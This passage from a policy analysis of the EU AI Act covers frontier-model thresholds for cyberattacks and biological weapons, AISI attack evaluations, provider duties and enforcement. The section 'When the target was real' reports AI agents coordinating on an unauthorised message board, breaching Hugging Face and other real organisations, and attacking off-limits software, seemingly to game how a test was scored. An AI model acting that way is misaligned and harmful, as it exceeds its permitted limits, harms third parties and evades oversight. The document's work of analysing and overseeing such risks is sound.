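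These advantages could outweigh a small difference in persuasiveness. Suppose a small model shifts opinion by 9 points per conversation and a frontier model by 12. One person can supervise 20 conversations at a time with the small model, but 200 with the frontier model because it makes fewer mistakes. The frontier model then produces about 13 times as much change for the same amount of human work:

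(200 × 12) ÷ (20 × 9) ≈ 13

Persuasiveness accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and the rest comes from autonomy. If real figures were similar, the most advanced models would increase the risk significantly, and the risk would be specific to them in the sense Hacker and colleagues defend.

The reply is plausible, but its numbers are invented because nobody has published the comparison. Some of the autonomy may come from the software around a model, which an operator could also connect to a smaller model. Open models are improving too, so a model's advantage at release may be gone a year later. Researchers could test the argument by running a small model and a frontier model in the same campaign software, in several languages, and comparing the cost per lasting change of opinion. If the frontier model proved much cheaper, tiers should be based on that cost, since a test of persuasion alone would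 miss most of the difference.

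## Which AI capabilities threaten public security, and where are the thresholds?

The AI capabilities that most clearly threaten public security are carrying out cyberattacks and helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers have written more definite thresholds for both than for manipulation, and by September 2026 they were treating several leading models as having reached some of them. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks because researchers can watch a model break into a test network, but nobody can safely test whether it helps someone build a working weapon.

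### What "public security" covers

The AI Act lists public security among the interests that a systemic risk can harm, but does not define it. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the term mainly in cases about free movement, where governments use it to justify restricting trade or expelling citizens of other EU countries. Its 2010 judgment in *Tsakouridis* (C-145/09) brings the earlier rulings together.

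German authorities wanted to expel Panagiotis Tsakouridis, a Greek citizen who had grown up in Germany and belonged to a drug-dealing gang. A court in Stuttgart annulled the expulsion, partly because he did not threaten the existence of the state, its institutions or the survival of the population. The Court of Justice defined public security more broadly, as covering both a country's internal and external security. It held that threats to institutions, essential public services, foreign relations or military interests can affect public security. Organised drug dealing could also threaten it if the dealing became intense enough to endanger the peace and physical safety of much of the population.

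A cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals would easily meet this description. An attack on its fuel supply would too, since the Court accepted in *Campus Oil* (1984) that a country's access to oil is a matter of public security. One stolen password would not, but the Court's reasoning about intensity suggests that many smaller crimes could together threaten public security, for example if criminals used a model to extort money from thousands of small firms at once.

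The expulsion cases may set a higher threshold than the AI Act does. A country can expel an EU citizen who has lived there for ten years only on "imperative grounds" of public security, which require a particularly serious threat. The Act has no such wording, though it requires a significant impact on the Union market. The Court could also read "public security" differently in a law about products.

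National security is related to public security but legally separate, and the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a judgment on the storage of phone and internet records, the EU Court of Justice treated threats to national security, such as terrorism that could destabilise a country, as more serious than threats to public security. Governments may therefore take more intrusive measures against national security threats. But the Court also ruled in *ZZ* (C-300/11), as quoted on the EU fundamental rights website Judging the Charter, that "the mere fact that a decision concerns State security" does not make EU law inapplicable.

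Article 2 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence agency builds a hacking tool on a commercial model, the tool can fall outside the Act. The company that sells the model also sells it to other customers, so it must still assess the risk that cyberattacks using the model pose to the public. This applies even if the likely attacker is a foreign state.

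Two of the Code of Practice's specified risks correspond closely to the Court's examples. Cyber offence mainly threatens institutions and essential services, while chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threaten the survival of the population. Loss of control is better understood as a possible cause of either, because a model could break into a system without being asked to.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

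OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. In the April 2025 version, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
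- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

"Hardened" means the owner has removed unnecessary weaknesses and added defences. The levels differ in how well the target is defended and how much help the model needs.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. On 1 September, about seven months after the February release, it classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

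Part of OpenAI's evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

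Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a user's computer if the user opened a malicious file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. This took it less than 12 hours, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket.

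Irregular, an outside laboratory that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges used real systems, but Socket reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

These results fit the Critical definition imperfectly, because it refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the evidence that OpenAI described in detail on 1 September concerned one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests were separate and may have used harder targets, so they do not contradict OpenAI's. Another company could have rated the same results High, because the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and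 it is better to err in that direction if a threshold is meant to bring in safeguards early.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical level. The company first delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

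### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which tests of single skills do not show. The model starts inside the network and must move from machine to machine until it can take sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine groups, so testers can measure how far a model gets even if it does not finish. The institute estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

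| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not given |

The results for the last two models come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covers a second network called "Cooling Tower". This network includes computers that control physical equipment, so attacking it is closer to attacking a power station or factory. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never completed it. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

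Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The difference between the two versions on The Last Ones could be luck, though the newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best models can do. A provider that tested only the first version would have missed the change.

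Even a 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker. If the attempts were independent and failures went unnoticed, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

### How quickly cyber capability is growing

AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to make models comparable. This limit understates what the newest models can do.

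In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

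The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. The larger problem is that the tests have become too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The method therefore tracks progress well on tasks of up to a few hours, but it cannot show how far beyond that the newest models could go, which is the range where a level such as Critical applies.

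AISI regards this growth as largely a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This matters for the AI Act, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The link between general capability and danger is much clearer for cyberattacks than for persuasion. Persuasiveness rises slowly with scale, and smaller models come close to the best, whereas one generation of models failed every attempt at a complete cyberattack and the next succeeded in several attempts out of ten.

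In 2025, freely downloadable models lagged the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months. AISI found in 2026 that this gap had narrowed, but could not tell whether freely downloadable models would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, restrictions on those two models will have given defenders less than a year to prepare.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first, CB-1, is mainly about how many people could cause harm. Anthropic (2026) describes it on its Transparency Hub as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is mainly about how severe the harm could be, and it covers new weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop.

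In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It applied CB-1 as a precaution. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, the company wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as CB-1, so it got at least the same safeguards, including real-time filters that block requests for weapons help.

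For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts who used Opus 5.5 for difficult research. They found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented studies because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right background did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. It still restricted access to some biology research functions, which it did not do for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models are on the same side of both thresholds but have different safeguards, so Anthropic also considers how close a model is to the next level.

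*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reports that the CB-2 threshold used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version sounds harder to meet. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged it to be below CB-2. That description seems closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

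CB-1 has the opposite problem, because more models are reaching it. Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October 2026, as having reached the threshold. If small models can give this kind of help, a provider might argue that the risk, like that of disinformation, is no longer specific to the most advanced models, but signatories of the Code must still assess it.

### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

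*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and without instruction in how to do the tasks.

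The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. People with AI did somewhat better on several individual tasks. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference could also have been chance. Those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner.

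Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 (a value below 1 would mean that AI lowered the chance of success). People with AI also got further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to succeed. At the success rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that AI did not transform what beginners could do in mid-2025, but weak evidence that it made no difference.

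The trial's implications for models of late 2026 are less clear. Some of the obstacles were physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does, and a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help much with that. The models also often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. People have also become more used to working with AI, whereas 40% of the trial participants with access to it never uploaded a photograph of their work.

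Participants also had an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker might have more training or several helpers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so Anthropic bases its CB-1 decisions on other kinds of test, and its decision for Haiku 5.5 on automated tests alone. The trial is a reason to doubt that high scores on such tests translate directly into an ability to make weapons. But it does not justify waiting for proof, since even a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success would matter.

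### When the target was real

In July 2026, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn known flaws into working attacks. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

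The researchers had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. A loss of control therefore led to a cyberattack, which combines two of the Code's risks. The incident probably did not threaten public security in the Court's sense, because it affected a private company and no essential public service, but the same behaviour directed at a hospital's network could. It also shows that agents can coordinate and break into a working company's systems without a malicious user.

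Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended and catastrophic ways from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents as the reason.

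OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities as reasons to tighten monitoring and containment during training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and reported that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is only partly reassuring, because developers often switch safeguards off to test a model's capabilities, and the model can then cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

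After the incident, OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding systems when given very difficult or impossible tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, however, an early version of Astra attacked more often than Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra attacked software that other programs depend on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

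Both results may be correct, since they come from different situations and possibly different versions of Astra. But a provider that relied only on OpenAI's test would conclude that the newer model was safer, and one that relied only on the institute's would conclude the reverse. Propensity seems to depend much more on the situation than capability does, so a threshold for loss of control would need tests in many settings.

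### Missing defenders and self-graded tests

The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because no security staff are watching for intruders and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

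The lack of defenders in the tests limits what the results show about banks or military networks, but it matters less for a small hospital or town council, which may have nobody watching its network at night. It is a stronger objection to rating a model Critical than to rating it High, because only the Critical definition requires hardened targets. AISI is building networks with active defences to test directly whether defenders change the results.

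Some evidence comes from more realistic systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a copy of its own research platform and found a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that a defended system can contain weaknesses its owners have missed, and that defenders can use models to find them before attackers do. Because staff worked alongside the models, it doesn't show what a model could do alone.

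Self-grading is harder to fix with better tests. OpenAI and Anthropic choose the thresholds, run many of the tests and interpret the results. In Anthropic's account of its ExploitGym scores, the model being evaluated also judges whether an attack used the intended flaw. Few regulators would accept this arrangement in a car safety test, though it probably makes little difference to the company's overall conclusion, because the agent must first obtain a secret password, which software can check.

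A company's finding about its own model is more credible when it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical delayed a valuable product, even if it also advertised how capable the model was. Anthropic's finding that its models have not reached CB-2 deserves closer examination, because it spares the company stricter measures and depends on a threshold that Anthropic wrote and reworded itself. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the finding depends heavily on tests that need human experts. Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests.

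Independent testing has helped in the cyber cases. Irregular's results supported OpenAI's claim of a large improvement and showed its limits. The UK AI Security Institute found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI had not found in its own published test. There is less outside evidence on biological weapons, partly because publishing the details could help an attacker.

### Why these thresholds are easier to write

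In a cyber test, the model either takes the data or does not. Persuasion has no such finishing line, since opinion can shift by any amount and a shift may come from honest argument. Weapons fall in between:

| Risk | What a test can count as success | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The model takes protected data or runs forbidden code | Whether the target is as well defended as real ones |
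| Known biological weapon | A beginner completes similar but harmless laboratory work | Whether the skills carry over to a dangerous organism |
| New biological weapon | Experts rate the model's research as good enough to replace a specialist's | How good that is, and whether the weapon would work |
| Mass manipulation | Average opinion moves by a set number of points | How large a shift is dangerous, and whether it was manipulation |

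The harm from cyberattacks is easier to foresee than the harm from disinformation. If a model shuts down the computers that control a water supply, people will lose water unless someone repairs the damage, but a disinformation campaign that changes opinions by ten points in a survey may not change any votes. A regulator can therefore connect a cyber threshold to a threat to public security in fewer steps, although it still has to estimate how many real systems resemble the ones in the test.

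A measurable tier for cyberattacks could be defined briefly, for example as a model completing The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview would have reached this tier with six successes in ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 would have missed it with three. With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was 30% would reach the tier by luck about 15% of the time. Running a hundred attempts would reduce the margin of error to about ten percentage points and would require only more computing time from the provider, whereas a persuasion test of similar quality needs thousands of volunteers.

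## What must a provider do once a model is classified, and who enforces it?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a detailed procedure for meeting these duties. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By early December, it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced any formal proceedings or fines.

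### From training run to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code learns on 1 January that its next model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it wants to release the model on 1 June. Under the Act and the Code, its timetable would look roughly like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 15 January | Notify the Commission |
| By 12 February | Approve a framework for managing systemic risk, then give it to the AI Office within five business days |
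| During training | Run quick tests at points the company has chosen in advance |
| Early April | Start looking for outside evaluators |
| Early May | Start the main evaluations |
| By 1 June | Give the AI Office a Model Report |
| By 1 December | Update the report |

The April and May dates, which are not fixed deadlines, allow 20 business days for a public call for evaluators and another 20 for the tests. Samwald and colleagues suggest both periods in the Code.

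The framework covers all the company's models and sets out the risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and who is responsible for what. In one arrangement the Code accepts, a board committee oversees the work, and monitoring falls to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. The company must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it.

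Before release, the company identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios for each one. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It can give these estimates in numbers or only in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare companies.

The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of following a fixed list of tasks. If the company relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable, it must also test how well that safeguard withstands attempts to get around it. For example, a filter that detects networks of fake accounts is of little use if their operator can avoid it by changing a few settings.

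The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict access, add safeguards or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. The company makes this decision itself, because the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release.

The company must also protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If it expects an attack by a state intelligence agency, which could spend far more, it must plan for that too. A model less capable than one anyone can download is exempt from the security measures, presumably because a thief would gain little.

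Outside evaluators must test the model too. They need expertise in the risk and must not depend financially on the company. If the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter for manipulation, because a good test needs thousands of volunteers and few organisations have run one.

The company brings all this together in the Model Report, which must justify its decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can look at what the model did as well as its scores. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay and the Office considers it to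 be acting in good faith.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model. The Code's suggested methods include watching social media for patterns of use, which might reveal a covert campaign. The company must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The company must normally update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable.

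### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company that is exempt from outside testing because its model is no riskier than an earlier one also doesn't have to give outside evaluators access after release. If the new model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison there.

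The comparison applies to one risk at a time. Suppose a company releases a small, cheap version of its main model. The new version scores lower on tests of biology and hacking, but the company has trained it to hold longer and friendlier conversations. The company could claim the exemption for weapons and cyberattacks but probably not for manipulation, because the new training might foreseeably make the model more persuasive.

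The company must know the earlier model well, so it can use another developer's model only if it has all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights. In practice most companies will use their own models. If the earlier model turns out not to be safe enough for comparison, the company has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

Small gains in capability could add up, because the Code lets companies disregard them if they do not materially increase the risk. Once a company has completed a model's assessment and the AI Office has the report, that model can apparently serve as the comparison for the next one, even if the company used the exemption for it. If ten successive models were each 2% better at a dangerous task than the one before, the last would be about 22% better than the original, though each comparison would have shown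 a gain of only 2%. The AI Office could prevent this by asking companies to compare each model with the original as well.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign at all.

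The duties in Article 55 apply to Meta even though it has not signed the Code. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information than a signatory. Signing does not prove compliance either, since the Code describes itself as a guide and not as conclusive evidence.

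Signing makes the most practical difference for harmful manipulation, which only signatories must assess in every case. If Meta, which has not signed, left it out, the AI Office would probably object. In its August notice, the European Commission named harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of these models must address, and did not limit this to signatories. The notice is not law, but it indicates what the AI Office is likely to ask about.

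### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Samwald and colleagues give signatories specific deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
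| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

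The two-day category is narrow because the disruption must be irreversible. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and staff restore them three days later, the disruption is serious but probably reversible, so the company would have five days to report it as a cybersecurity breach.

None of the deadlines is specific to disinformation or election interference. Such a case has to qualify as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, unless it also involves one of the other harms. Suppose that ten days before a European Parliament election, a company discovers that someone has used its model to run 20,000 fake accounts that falsely tell citizens from ethnic minorities they are not entitled to vote. With no deaths or hacking involved, the company must look for an obligation under EU law that someone has breached. If the operator chose recipients by using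 data about their ethnic origin, it probably broke EU data protection law, and the company would have 15 days to report, which is until five days after the vote.

If the operator had sent the same false message to everyone, without using personal data, a breach would be harder to identify. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to vote in European Parliament elections, but it mainly binds public authorities, not private propagandists. That right would not apply in a national parliamentary election. The company might reasonably conclude that it had no serious incident to report, although the campaign could be exactly the kind of harmful manipulation it had assessed before release.

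The company might still have to update its Model Report, because the campaign could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. But the Code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time", so the AI Office might not receive it until well after the election.

Treating manipulation differently is partly justified, because a company can confirm a break-in more quickly than it can establish that a campaign changed anyone's mind. But the company could report that its model was running thousands of fake accounts without knowing whether they had any effect. If the deadline started when the company discovered a large covert campaign, the company would not need to establish the effect first.

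### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. It exercises these powers through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so an election campaign run through another company's app could involve one regulator for the app and another for the model.

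The least intrusive power is a request for information. According to Mondaq, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to provide and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

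The Commission can then require the provider to fix a problem or reduce a risk, and in serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Withdrawal would have less effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A provider can be fined for breaking its duties, ignoring a request for information or obstructing an evaluation.

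Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has set up a channel for these complaints and a tool for whistleblowers.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. The more reliable date is 24 August, given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent them. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE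 réclame des informations* (2026) reports that she published it on the weekend of 29 August.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and its recipients included some developers of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Much of this first round therefore concerned copyright and transparency rather than systemic risk.

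On safety, the AI Office asked how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

The Office sent the two companies further questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the Office sent these on the previous Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about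 claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* instead dates the Commission's contact with the companies about the incidents to October. The Commission may have contacted them more than once. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), from the French technology blog KultureGeek, reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

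In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Do the duties cover a model during testing?

The main legal obstacle to a case against OpenAI or Anthropic is that the incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing outside the law's scope. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said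 this had happened with Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess those risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted the Code, which covers development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models the Act excludes, and Article 55 applies only to models within the definition. The Commission's case would be strongest if a company had been testing a model it already sold in the EU.

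The official's interpretation also fits poorly with rules meant to apply before anyone is hurt, because a company's careless testing would become a breach only once a model had escaped and affected someone. A court could still accept the interpretation, because otherwise the Act might not apply at all.

The Hugging Face attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies could also argue, then, that they should not be fined for conduct in that period. This argument would not help with incidents after 2 August or with misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

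### Does the system depend on companies' own word?

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. It asks the Commission to follow its information requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

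The description is largely accurate, since a provider grades most of its own tests, calculates its own compute and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Outside evaluators provide a check, but the provider selects them. Fines for misleading answers deter lying only if the AI Office has some other way to find out the truth.

Virkkunen has supplied some of the best evidence for the letter's argument. She told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, even an honest provider would send the AI Office an incomplete report.

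The Commission prefers to start with dialogue. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some providers did not receive a request in August because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. She told ECO that the first step is always a request for information, though investigations can follow. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

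This approach has had some success. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). A company that expected an immediate investigation might have consulted its lawyers first and said less. The AI Office also has much to learn about how developers test and contain their models, and it can learn faster if developers cooperate.

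Dialogue worked less well when the Commission wanted access to a model. In May, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced an agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed", as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

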